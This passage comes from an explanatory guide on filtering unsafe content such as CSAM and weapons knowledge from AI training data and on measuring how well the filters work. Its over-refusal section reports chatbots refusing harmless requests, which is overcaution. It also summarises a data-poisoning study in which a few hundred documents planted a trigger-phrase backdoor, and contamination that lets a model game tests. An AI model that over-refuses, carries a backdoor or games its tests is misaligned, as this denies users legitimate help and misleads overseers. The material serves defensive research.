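The 72% is closer to a measure of precision and the 90% to a measure of recall, so the two are not directly comparable. The share of cases that lead to a ban depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier.

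The most troubling result is that detection was worse for Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues report from the model card that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

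Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless welcome the model card, arguing that hiding such gaps wouldn't make them go away. Technology companies have relied on a handful of classifiers whose makers publish no comparable figures, so OpenAI's could be better or worse than its competitors'. The commentators expect similar bias in other classifiers, because researchers have found it in text moderation and image filtering for years. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, a launch partner for the classifier, so their view is not entirely disinterested.

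The cause of the gap is unclear. The training data may include too few images of Black children, and the test images may not represent real cases. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories don't measure appearance. They suggest that a classifier trained on other material, such as Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database, might perform quite differently. ROOST has begun independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. In its model card, OpenAI calls for a shared benchmark, which would help answer the question.

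They reasonably praise the disclosure, but the classifier's performance doesn't deserve the same praise. A developer who cleaned a dataset with this classifier alone would probably miss abusive images of Black children at more than twice the rate for other children. A lower threshold would catch more images in every group, though it might not close the gap. It is also more practical for a dataset developer than for a social network, because deleting an innocent picture from a training set doesn't block anyone's account.

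OpenAI offers the classifier free, but only to organisations it has approved. They must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. This requirement makes sense because the classifier raises false alarms, but a small group that builds datasets may have no one trained for the work.

### Keeping images of children apart from sexual content

Even if a filter removed all CSAM from the training data, an image generator could still produce it by combining concepts. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. *Protect your AI model from misuse*, a checklist from Thorn, a US non-profit that also sells detection tools, advises developers not only to remove illegal files but also to separate content that shows children from adult sexual material in their image, video and audio training data. The checklist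 doesn't explain this advice, but the reason is presumably that models can combine the two.

A model's developer has to decide which of the two to leave out. Some policy proposals favour leaving out images of children. Ana-Maria Cretu of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and her collaborators tested that option in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025).

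*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) compared more than twenty automated methods of detecting children in pictures. These methods detected about 94% of the images of children, and the most accurate ones needed a lot of computation. If a dataset had 100 million pictures of children, a filter with that detection rate would miss about six million.

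The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. They could not lawfully test for the real harm, so they measured how many attempts it took to generate a harmless substitute, a picture of a child wearing glasses. Filtering added at most about ten attempts. They also found that further training can restore a removed concept even if the filter was perfect. They conclude that filtering out images of children gives limited protection if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and none if anyone can download and modify it.

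When a company runs the model itself, ten extra attempts may matter more than the researchers' conclusion suggests, because each attempt gives the company's guardrails another chance to detect and block the user. This protection depends on combining filtering with guardrails, and filtering alone would still not stop a determined person.

Filtering out pictures of children also changed what the models drew in response to innocent prompts. Given the prompt "mother", models trained on unfiltered data often drew a woman with a baby. After filtering, the babies disappeared, as intended, but the women looked noticeably older. Pictures of children often include parents, toys and playgrounds, so removing those pictures leaves a model with fewer examples of these things to learn from.

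Cretu's team did not test the opposite choice, removing adult sexual content and keeping images of children. That looks like the better option for a general-purpose image generator, because few users need pornography and many will want images of a birthday party or a school. It probably has the same weakness in open-weight models, where further training could restore what the filter removed.

It is also an open question how thoroughly a dataset must be cleaned. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, cites research suggesting that a model needs a certain number of examples before it can combine concepts. If so, the number of images left matters more than the percentage removed, and a filter that is adequate for a small dataset could fail on a large one. In the example above, a filter that removed 99.9% of the pictures would still leave 100,000. *Position* asks whether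 that would be enough and calls for formal guarantees, since the law prevents researchers from testing models exhaustively.

### A lawsuit over xAI's training data

A proposed class action in the United States could test whether a developer is liable for illegal material in its training data. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), a survivor of childhood abuse, suing as Jane Doe, filed the suit on 26 August 2026 against xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. She alleges that xAI used images of her abuse to build Grok's image and video generator, and that Grok has since produced new illegal images of her and other victims. No court had ruled on the allegations when the article appeared in early September.

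The complaint also argues that illegal material posted on the social network X or generated by Grok could enter the next round of training, because xAI's terms make public posts and Grok's outputs training data by default. Deleting a post later would not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Developers who train on users' posts or a model's outputs can check them before each round, using hash matching for known illegal images and a classifier for new ones.

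The plaintiff wants compensation for victims and an order that xAI stop generating, possessing or transporting such material and destroy what it has created. Proving what was in the training data may be hard, because outsiders can't search a company's private dataset the way anyone could examine LAION-5B. The evidence may have to come from xAI under a court order.

Tech Times UK includes no reply from xAI to this lawsuit. In a separate case against users it accuses of using Grok to generate CSAM, the company said it had made more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026, and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. Those figures appear to concern how people used Grok and don't address the allegation about xAI's training data.

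## How do you measure whether a filter works?

A developer who says that a filter "works" may mean that its classifier scores well on labelled examples, that little unsafe content remains in the dataset, or that a model trained on the dataset behaves better. Each claim needs its own measurement. Scoring labelled examples takes minutes once the labels exist. Estimating how much unsafe content remains requires reading large samples of the documents the filter kept. Training a model takes the most resources, but it is the only direct test of whether filtering improves the model's behaviour, which is the developer's original goal.

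A filter can do well on one measurement and badly on another. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compares filters that select good training text from the web. The filter that agreed best with human annotators had an AUC of about 82%, which means it would rank a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one about 82% of the time. A model trained on its selection scored about 28.5% on a set of benchmarks. Several fastText filters produced models that scored above 31%, although the best and worst fastText filters both had AUCs of only about 73%.

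Two classifiers with similar scores can make different choices. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a small and a large classifier that did about equally well on labelled documents but ranked documents differently. Adding the documents that the large one rated most highly gave the most consistent benchmark gains, so the small one had been rejecting valuable text. Scores were a better guide for Reflection AI, where the classifier that ranked first on a held-out sample of ordinary web pages also selected the best training data. The company had to train models to find this out.

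These filters look for quality, which is common. Unsafe content is usually rare, and that makes the first two measurements much harder to interpret.

### Rare content

Suppose a corpus has one billion documents, of which 0.1% are harmful. A filter removes 95% of the harmful documents (its recall) and mistakenly removes 1% of the acceptable ones (its false positive rate).

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
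|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | 950,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,940,000 |
| **Kept** | 50,000 | 989,010,000 | 989,060,000 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Precision is 950,000 / 10,940,000, or about 9%. As with abusive images in web data, false positives far outnumber correct removals, although the filter removes only 1.1% of the corpus.

On a typical test set, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable documents, the same filter would remove 950 of the harmful ones and ten of the acceptable ones, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. Its F1 on the corpus is only 0.16 because harmful documents are much rarer there. A published F1 is therefore hard to use without knowing how common harmful items were in the test set.

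Misses are also harder to count than false positives. *DEMUN* (2026) describes a search for sheet music in four million page images. The first filter flagged about 100,000 images, of which about 1,500 contained music. The researchers could count the false positives by checking the flagged images, but counting the misses would have required checking all four million.

### Reading what the filter kept

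Precision is easy to estimate. If reviewers read 400 random documents from the removed pile in the example, they will find about 35 harmful ones, which gives the precision to within about three percentage points. Spreading some of the sample across the reasons for removal can also catch a badly written rule that removes too few documents to show up much in a random sample. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, a second reader checked 122 of 591 rejected papers, including at least two for each of 41 reasons for rejection, and restored seven.

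Misses are in the kept pile, where almost everything is acceptable. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random kept documents and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the pile is harmful, the chance of drawing *n* acceptable documents in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest share that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With a sample of 10,000 documents, the upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. For 989 million documents, that is nearly 300,000, six times the number the filter really missed. If the developer's count of 950,000 correct removals is right, the sample shows only that recall is at least 76%.

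Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains its use in drug trials, where a drug may cause a side effect that wasn't seen in the trial. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how the company estimates the share of Facebook and Instagram views that go to forbidden content. It also gives only upper limits for the rarest violations.

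Even if the kept pile contained 50,000 harmful documents, a random sample of 10,000 documents would include none of them about 60% of the time. To lower the bound to 50,000, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 documents without finding a harmful one, which would take nearly 500 hours at 30 seconds each.

Statements about sample size can hide this problem. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) criticise vendors of software for searching legal documents, who often describe a random sample of 2,400 documents as having a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin doesn't apply to recall, which depends only on the relevant documents in the sample. In the billion-document corpus, a sample of 2,400 would contain two or three harmful documents.

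Reviewers' mistakes matter more as the content gets rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. A standard formula corrects for this, where *f* is the labeller's false positive rate and *r* its recall:

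true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

With a recall of 90%, the labeller would measure 0.19%, and the formula corrects that to 0.10%. But the formula needs an accurate value of *f*. A developer who thought that *f* was 0.12% would get 0.08%. In the kept pile, where only 0.005% of documents are harmful, the correction would subtract one number from another almost equal to it. It is safer to have a second person read every item marked harmful.

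Expectations can bias reviewers too. A reviewer who knows that the filter kept a document may read it less suspiciously, so reviewers should get a shuffled mix of kept and removed documents without being told which is which. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the earlier decision to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

Another bias comes from testing until the result is good enough. A developer might lower the threshold step by step and stop as soon as recall on a labelled sample reaches the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) analyses the equivalent practice in legal searches and shows that true recall then falls short of the target on average. In the paper's example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, expected recall is about 45%. The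 shortfall is under one percentage point with 100 relevant documents, but samples seldom contain that many examples of rare content. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on one sample and testing it on a new one.

### Looking where misses are likely

Misses are more common just below the threshold than among documents with very low scores, so stratified sampling can help. The developer divides the documents into bands by score, samples some bands more heavily, and weights each band by its true size. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014.

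Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 misses in the billion-document corpus are among the nine million documents just below the threshold. Reviewers read 5,000 documents from this band and 5,000 from the other 980 million.

| Band | Documents | Misses | Found in 5,000 | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9 million | 40,000 | about 22 | Roughly 25,000–60,000 misses |
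| All lower scores | 980 million | 10,000 | probably 0 | At most about 590,000 misses |

The developer now has some misses to study and a fair estimate of how many are near the threshold. But the upper bound for the rest of the corpus is twice what it was with a random sample, because the developer checked only half as many documents from it. Stratified sampling works well if the classifier's low scores are reliable, but it is a weak check on whether they are.

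Pinterest's version is more likely to select items with higher risk scores and more views, but every item has some chance of selection. The estimate gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen, so one harmful item with a very low score can change the result substantially. In the table, finding one harmful item in the lower band would add 196,000 to the estimate. Pinterest sends such items to experts before accepting a sudden rise. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the ideal sampling plan would require knowing the labels in advance, so any real plan depends on a guess about where the errors are.

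A developer can measure a filter's recall without searching for misses by planting harmful documents in the corpus and counting how many the filter removes. If it removes 475 of 500, its recall on documents like those is 95%, give or take two points. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests privacy in a similar way, by inserting "canaries", such as random strings of characters, into private data to see whether a system reveals them. Unlike a canary, which should be unmistakable, a planted document should look like the harmful documents already in the corpus, including badly scanned pages and long articles with one dangerous paragraph.

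The planted documents, which cannot lawfully include CSAM, have to go in before the first stage of a cascade, or the test will not count what the early stages lose. Grossman and Cormack accuse vendors of making this mistake by reporting the recall of their software while ignoring what keyword searches had already discarded. The developer also needs a list of the planted items so that it can remove the ones the filter missed.

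A second filter can find misses that planted test documents don't cover. Suppose it flags documents in a sample of the original corpus, reviewers confirm that 8,000 are harmful, and the first filter had removed 7,600 of them. This suggests that the first filter's recall is 95%, provided these 8,000 are typical of all harmful documents. If a fifth of the harmful documents are calmly written and both filters miss them all, the first filter's true recall is 76%.

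When a second filter is used to check the first, its independence matters more than its accuracy. *DEMUN* retrained its filter from a different random starting point and found that the new versions missed 1–2% of the known sheet music. The paper describes this as an estimate of only the non-systematic misses, since the retrained filters would share any blind spot that came from the training data. Training the second filter on different examples would make it a better check.

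Language models make much larger samples affordable. Pinterest's model labels content at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Suppose a model with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% reads one million kept documents. It would flag about 45 harmful documents and 1,000 acceptable ones, and a person could check them all in about nine hours. The estimate would be roughly 50,000 misses across the whole corpus, give or take 15,000. For a corpus like this one, that is a much better use of reviewers' time than having them read 10,000 random documents, which would take 83 hours. The estimate depends on the 90% recall figure being accurate, so the developer should first test the model on planted items.

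All these methods count documents, but a document that the filter rightly keeps can still contain a harmful passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its classifiers labelled 18% of documents as medical, but about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

### Anthropic's 2025 study

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published an unusually complete test of their weapons filter, from the classifiers to the trained models. They tried several ways of scoring documents.

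| Method | How it scores a document | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Learns from labelled harmful and harmless text | A small language model |
| Prompted classifier | Applies written rules, in two versions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well a weapons specialist and an ordinary model predict the text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | Adds up evidence from words and word pairs | No language model |
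| Named entities | Measures the density of terms from a list of dangerous names | No language model |

They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful ones, a version of the model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. They left the named-entity list out of this comparison because it covers only some of the harms.

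Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier to scan it. They tried that classifier alone, with the named-entity list as an additional way to flag documents, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the model trained on filtered data might have done worse simply because it had less training data.

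The fine-tuned classifier alone was the best choice. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing would get 25% by guessing, and the researchers count only what exceeds that:

- unfiltered: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing
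- filtered: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing
- reduction: 1 − 5.8/8.7 = 0.33

Subtracting the guesses makes sense, but dividing by a number as small as 8.7 also magnifies the noise. If the two margins of error are independent, the reduction is 33%, plus or minus about six percentage points. If every answer is either learned or guessed at random, filtering reduced the share of questions the model had learned to answer from about 12% to 8%. The unfiltered model had learned few of the answers, and the result may not carry over to a stronger model. The researchers also picked this threshold from several they had tested, which tends to make a result look slightly better than it is.

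At that threshold, filtering did not significantly reduce the models' abilities in prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

Adding the prompted classifier, which had performed best on the synthetic documents, made the filter worse. The models' weapons-related scores rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, though a model can learn the definition from examples. The synthetic documents were all answers to exam-style questions, whereas a web corpus includes patents, forum threads and partly relevant lecture notes. The prompted classifier also used the same model that generated the synthetic documents, which may have made them easier for it to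 classify.

Combining the classifiers may also have hurt. If the second step removed only documents that both classifiers flagged, it could only lower recall, as in any cascade. Lower recall would explain a weaker effect on the trained models, but not a rise in their weapons-related scores, which may just be noise.

The researchers read some of the flagged documents and found that they matched the harm the filter was meant to remove, which is evidence about precision. They don't report an estimate of how many harmful documents the filter missed, so it isn't clear whether the remaining 5.8 points came from misses or from ordinary science the filter correctly kept.

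### How many misses are too many?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a few thousand harmful documents could affect a model even when mixed with a billion others. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They added malicious documents that taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. Success depended on the number of malicious documents, and hardly at all on their share of the data. A few hundred were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

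If that holds for other kinds of harm, developers should limit the number of misses, as they may have to for pictures of children, instead of setting a target for recall. If a model can tolerate 1,000 harmful documents, a corpus containing one million of them needs a filter with 99.9% recall, and a corpus containing ten million needs 99.99%.

But the 50,000 misses in the example differ from poisoned documents because they cover many subjects, while an attacker writes every document to teach a model the same behaviour. Anthropic stresses that the behaviour in the experiment was simple and low-stakes, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the effect survives safety training. The malicious documents would not have fitted any category in a typical harm taxonomy, so a filter for unsafe content might have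 missed them all.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about ordinary misses. It describes an attempt to keep a small model from learning Spanish by filtering Spanish stories out of its training data. The benefit dropped quickly when even a few stories slipped through. This may be a hard case, because every missed story teaches the same language, but dangerous knowledge can also be repeated across documents. If ten websites carry the same recipe and the filter removes nine copies, its recall is 90%, but the recipe is still in the dataset. For this kind of content, it would be more useful to plant several versions of each dangerous fact and count the facts that survive in any version.

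### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. If a document has a probability *p* of being harmful, keeping it has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false positive). Removal is the better choice when

p > C(false positive) / (C(false positive) + C(miss))

If missing a harmful document is as bad as removing a harmless one, the filter should remove documents that are more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 50 times as bad, it should remove any document whose probability of being harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. A classifier's score usually isn't a true probability, so the developer has to sample documents from each score band and check what share are harmful.

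The earlier stratified sample provides the figures for this calculation. The band just below the threshold held nine million documents, 40,000 of them harmful. Removing the whole band would raise recall from 95% to 99% but remove another 8.96 million acceptable documents, or 224 for each harmful one. That loss is not worthwhile if the harmful documents are crude insults, but it probably is if they are instructions for making a nerve agent. This decision depends on the band's figures rather than the filter's overall precision of 9%, because documents near the threshold are less likely to be harmful than those far above it.

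Many developers instead choose the threshold with the highest F1, which ignores the harm each kind of error does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from a corpus as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the data. They instead removed the top-scoring fifth of the corpus, which took out 99% of the medical documents with 45% precision. *Deep Ignorance* made a similar choice with its biology filter, which removed more than 8% of the training data. Shilov and colleagues report that this filter had 98% recall and 44% precision.

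No formula can determine how much each kind of filtering error matters. This also changes as the filter removes more, since losing one virology textbook out of a hundred matters less than losing the last one. Mistaken removals may also affect some groups of writers more than others. A rough ratio is still useful, because writing down "we would give up 200 acceptable pages to remove one of these" gives colleagues something definite to disagree with.

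### When to measure again

A measurement applies to one criterion, one classifier and one body of text, and a developer should repeat it when any of them changes. A new web crawl, for example, may contain slang or AI-generated pages unlike the text the classifier was trained on.

Pinterest measures every day and alerts someone when the weekly figure moves by more than a set amount. The company then has its model relabel the same sample and sends the most influential items to experts, to find out whether the content or the labelling has changed. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a set of expert-labelled examples that the company uses to check its labelling as policies change.

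A dataset developer could run the same two checks on each new crawl and wouldn't need daily figures. A fixed set of expert-labelled items would show whether the classifier's behaviour had changed, and a fresh random sample would show whether the web had changed. Someone would have to relabel the fixed set whenever the criterion changed. The developer should also recheck the filter if a trained model can produce information that the filter was supposed to remove, starting by searching the kept documents for that information.

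## How are necessary test cases kept when unsafe content is removed?

Safety tests, classifier training sets and the fixed sets of expert-labelled items used to check whether a filter has changed all depend on harmful examples. A developer who runs one filter over every dataset the company holds will delete those examples and lose the means of checking safety. This is easy to overlook, because a test still produces a score when its hardest questions are missing.

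### A coverage table

It helps to decide what each test item is for before deciding whether to delete it. For the homework helper for teenagers, the developer could follow four steps.

1. **List the behaviours to test.** The helper should refuse to describe methods of self-harm and should direct a distressed student to help. It should also still be willing to discuss *Romeo and Juliet*.
2. **Build a coverage table.** Each cell combines a harm category, a severity, a language and a form of request, such as a direct question or a role-play.
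3. **Mark the cells each item serves.** An item that fits nowhere may be useless, or it may point to a behaviour that nobody thought to list, so a reviewer should check the list before throwing it out.
4. **Remove only items that serve no cell or duplicate others.** Two requests that differ by a comma are duplicates. A slang version of a formal request is not, since a model may refuse one and answer the other.

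The coverage table applies only to the test set, so the criterion for the helper's training data stays as strict as before. The exclusion log should record why each harmful item is kept.

The table can't include every combination. Crossing SALAD-Bench's 66 categories with three severities, five languages and four forms of request would make 3,960 cells, or 198,000 items at 50 per cell. A developer has to choose the combinations that matter for the product and deliberately leave the others untested.

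Suppose the helper's test set has 250 requests about self-harm, and a colleague runs the company's toxicity filter over it by mistake. The filter works mainly on English and scores long, graphic role-plays highest.

| Severity, language and form | Items before | Safe answers | Items after | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, English, direct | 50 | 49 | 50 | 49 |
| Mild, Spanish, direct | 50 | 47 | 50 | 47 |
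| Severe, English, direct | 50 | 45 | 10 | 9 |
| Severe, English, role-play | 50 | 30 | 0 | – |
| Severe, Spanish, direct | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| **All** | **250** | **211 (84%)** | **150** | **137 (91%)** |

The model is the same, but its safety score has risen from 84% to 91%. The emptied cell held 20 of its 39 failures.

Giving each remaining cell equal weight doesn't fix this, because the average is still about 90%. It would be more honest to report the role-play cell as untested. The model's true rate there could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the average over all five cells could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The third row has a similar problem, because nine safe answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 56%. A developer should set a minimum number of items per cell and treat any cell below it as empty.

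### Substitutes for the worst items

Some cells require items that a developer would rather not keep, such as a request containing half of a working nerve-agent recipe. The developer can use several kinds of substitute, but each tests less than the original would.

The simplest method is to replace the dangerous detail with a placeholder, as in "Explain how to make [agent] from [precursor]." A redacted item can test whether a model refuses an openly dangerous request, but not whether it recognises danger from the chemistry alone, such as when someone asks about an obscure precursor and never mentions a weapon. A classifier trained on redacted items may also learn to treat square brackets as a sign of harmful content.

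Synthetic items, usually written by a language model, can fill a cell in minutes. But they tend to have fewer spelling mistakes and less slang than real requests, and a model trained to refuse may not write the worst ones at all. Results on synthetic items can also mislead. When Chen and colleagues built a weapons filter, adding the classifier that did best on synthetic documents made the filter worse. Even a few dozen real examples are useful for checking whether the synthetic ones resemble them.

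A proxy question asks about something harmless that is closely related to dangerous knowledge. A model that does badly on such questions probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too. WMDP, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions of this kind on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers chose knowledge that comes just before the hazardous part or is closely related to it so that they could publish the questions, and they removed any that seemed too sensitive.

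A high WMDP score is harder to interpret, because picking the right answer out of four is much easier than writing a protocol or working out why an experiment failed. WMDP also measures a model's knowledge, so it can't test whether the model refuses. A model could answer every question correctly and still refuse every request for help making a weapon. The proxy that Cretu's team used for images, a child wearing glasses, has a comparable gap, because a model that combines those two concepts poorly might combine others better.

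For the most dangerous cells, a developer could use substitute test items in daily work and have a government laboratory run a small set of real ones before a release.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A test set also needs requests that sound alarming but that a good model should answer. Without them, a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score. For example, one version of the homework helper might refuse 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while another refuses 99% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. The second version would score higher on a test with only harmful requests, but it would be nearly useless to a student writing about the Holocaust.

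XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test for this fault. It has 250 safe requests of ten types, written by hand, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One safe request is for instructions on killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Llama 2, with its default instructions, refused 38% of the safe requests outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%.

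OR-Bench, from Justin Cui and colleagues in 2024, is far larger, with 80,000 requests. A language model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and other models filtered out those that seemed dangerous. The models that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. There are too many requests to check every label by hand, so some of those labeled harmless may be ones a model should refuse.

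The XSTest scores come from models that are now three years old. FalseReject, a 2025 test by Zhehao Zhang and colleagues with requests in 44 categories, found that unnecessary refusals remained a problem across 29 models. Several generations of models have appeared since then.

A toxicity filter tends to remove the same harmless prompts that a chatbot wrongly refuses, because both react to words such as "kill". Filtering the tests therefore removes the model's worst mistakes from the counts of both unnecessary refusals and harmful answers, so both scores improve even though the model has not changed. These harmless prompts need their own cells in the coverage table, next to the harmful requests they resemble.

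### Keeping tests out of the training data

A developer who keeps harmful items for testing also needs to keep them out of the training data. If a safety test leaks into that data with refusals as the answers, the model may learn to refuse the test's questions but still answer similar ones, so the test would overstate how safe the model is.

The first protection is to store the test set in an account that the training pipeline cannot read, so that a mistyped folder name causes an error instead of letting the model train on the test cases. Only a few named people should have access, and the system should record each time one of them opens or copies the files. Testing another company's model can also leak the test set, because the questions pass through that company's servers. The tester needs an agreement that the company won't keep the questions or train on them.

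Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. As a compromise, MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice requests for AILuminate and keeps another 12,000 hidden for official results.

When a test does become public, its makers usually protect it by putting a marker string, a long random code, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the code and drop any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks, includes such a code, but OpenAI said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

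A marker string works only if every developer searches for it, and it protects only the files that still contain it. Someone who pastes ten of the test questions into a blog post will probably leave out the string.

In an overlap search, the developer needs no marker and instead looks for text that a test item and a training document share. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of about 13 words. For GPT-4, it searched for three random 50-character pieces of each test item. Exact matching works fairly well on long exam questions, but safety tests are harder because many of their items are short. "How can I kill a Python process?" has seven words, so a 13-word search could never find it, and a seven-word search would also return every programming forum where somebody has asked the same question.

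Exact matching cannot detect rephrased test questions. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded copies of test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original tests, and overlap searches did not detect the copies. The researchers proposed searching for training items with a similar meaning to the test questions, then using a strong language model to check whether each one is a rewording. The language model checks only the items found by the search, so it cannot catch a rewording that the search misses.

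No search can prove that a model hasn't seen the test items, so a developer should also compare scores on old and new ones. Suppose a model answers safely on 95% of 200 public requests but only 80% of 200 new ones written for the same cells. The gap is 15 points, give or take six. The model may have seen the public requests, or the new ones may be harder. Testing an older model on both sets would help to tell which. The developer should therefore keep a reserve of unused items for each cell and use them a few at a time.

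### Testing image models without making illegal images

CSAM poses problems for testing as well as storage. A tester who gets an image generator to produce CSAM may commit a crime, and under US law even the attempt is illegal, whatever the tester's intent, as Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation*. The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to look for signs of harmful training inside a model without generating an image. MIT announced the method in July 2026.

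They study LoRA adaptors, small add-on files that specialise an image generator, for instance in watercolours or in one person's face. Adaptors take little computing power to train and are easy to share, and offenders make them to produce images of particular children. Sites that host adaptors, such as CivitAI, can't test each one by hand. CivitAI reports hundreds of thousands of new ones in a single month.

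A typical image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. The researchers' method, Gaussian probing, makes use of the steps in between:

1. Attach the adaptor to the original model and feed in random noise, with no written prompt.
2. Run the noise-removal steps and record the numbers inside chosen layers of the model at each step.
3. Average those numbers over all the steps, and over many samples of noise.
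4. Give the averages to a simple classifier, trained on adaptors whose purpose is already known.

With *m* samples of noise and *T* steps, the description of an adaptor *A* is

Φ(A) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(A, νⱼ)

where νⱼ is one sample of noise and Hₜ is the set of numbers recorded at step *t*. The software never turns the result into an image.

An easier approach would be to train a classifier on the numbers in the adaptor file. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried this on about a thousand adaptors from CivitAI, some for adult sexual content and some for ordinary images, and it did as well as Gaussian probing, with an AUC of 0.92. But people who make pornographic adaptors tend to train them differently, which leaves larger numbers in the file. The classifier was relying on this difference. When the researchers rescaled the numbers in the test files to remove it, the classifier's AUC fell to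 0.83, while Gaussian probing scored 0.94. An offender could easily rescale a file in the same way to get past the simpler method.

The researchers then tested the method on adaptors made for CSAM, which they accessed through authorised organisations without handling any abusive images.

| Image generator | CSAM adaptors tested | Detected | Highest miss rate the sample can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
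| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

The last column uses the exact form of the earlier rule for samples with no misses and assumes that the adaptors are independent. If one offender made several of the adaptors, the true limits are higher.

WebWire's press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* calls this 100% accuracy, but the figure is recall. The method also wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adaptors for the first two generators and 4.2% for FLUX.1-dev, where security and computing limits restricted the researchers to four noise samples instead of 512. At a rate of 1%, a site receiving 100,000 ordinary adaptors a month would get 1,000 false alarms, and its staff couldn't resolve them by generating a few pictures. Some flagged adult adaptors may not be mistakes, since their makers could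 have trained them partly on abusive images. Suriyakumar and colleagues sensibly describe the results as evidence that the types can be told apart in this data, and do not promise near-perfect detection in use.

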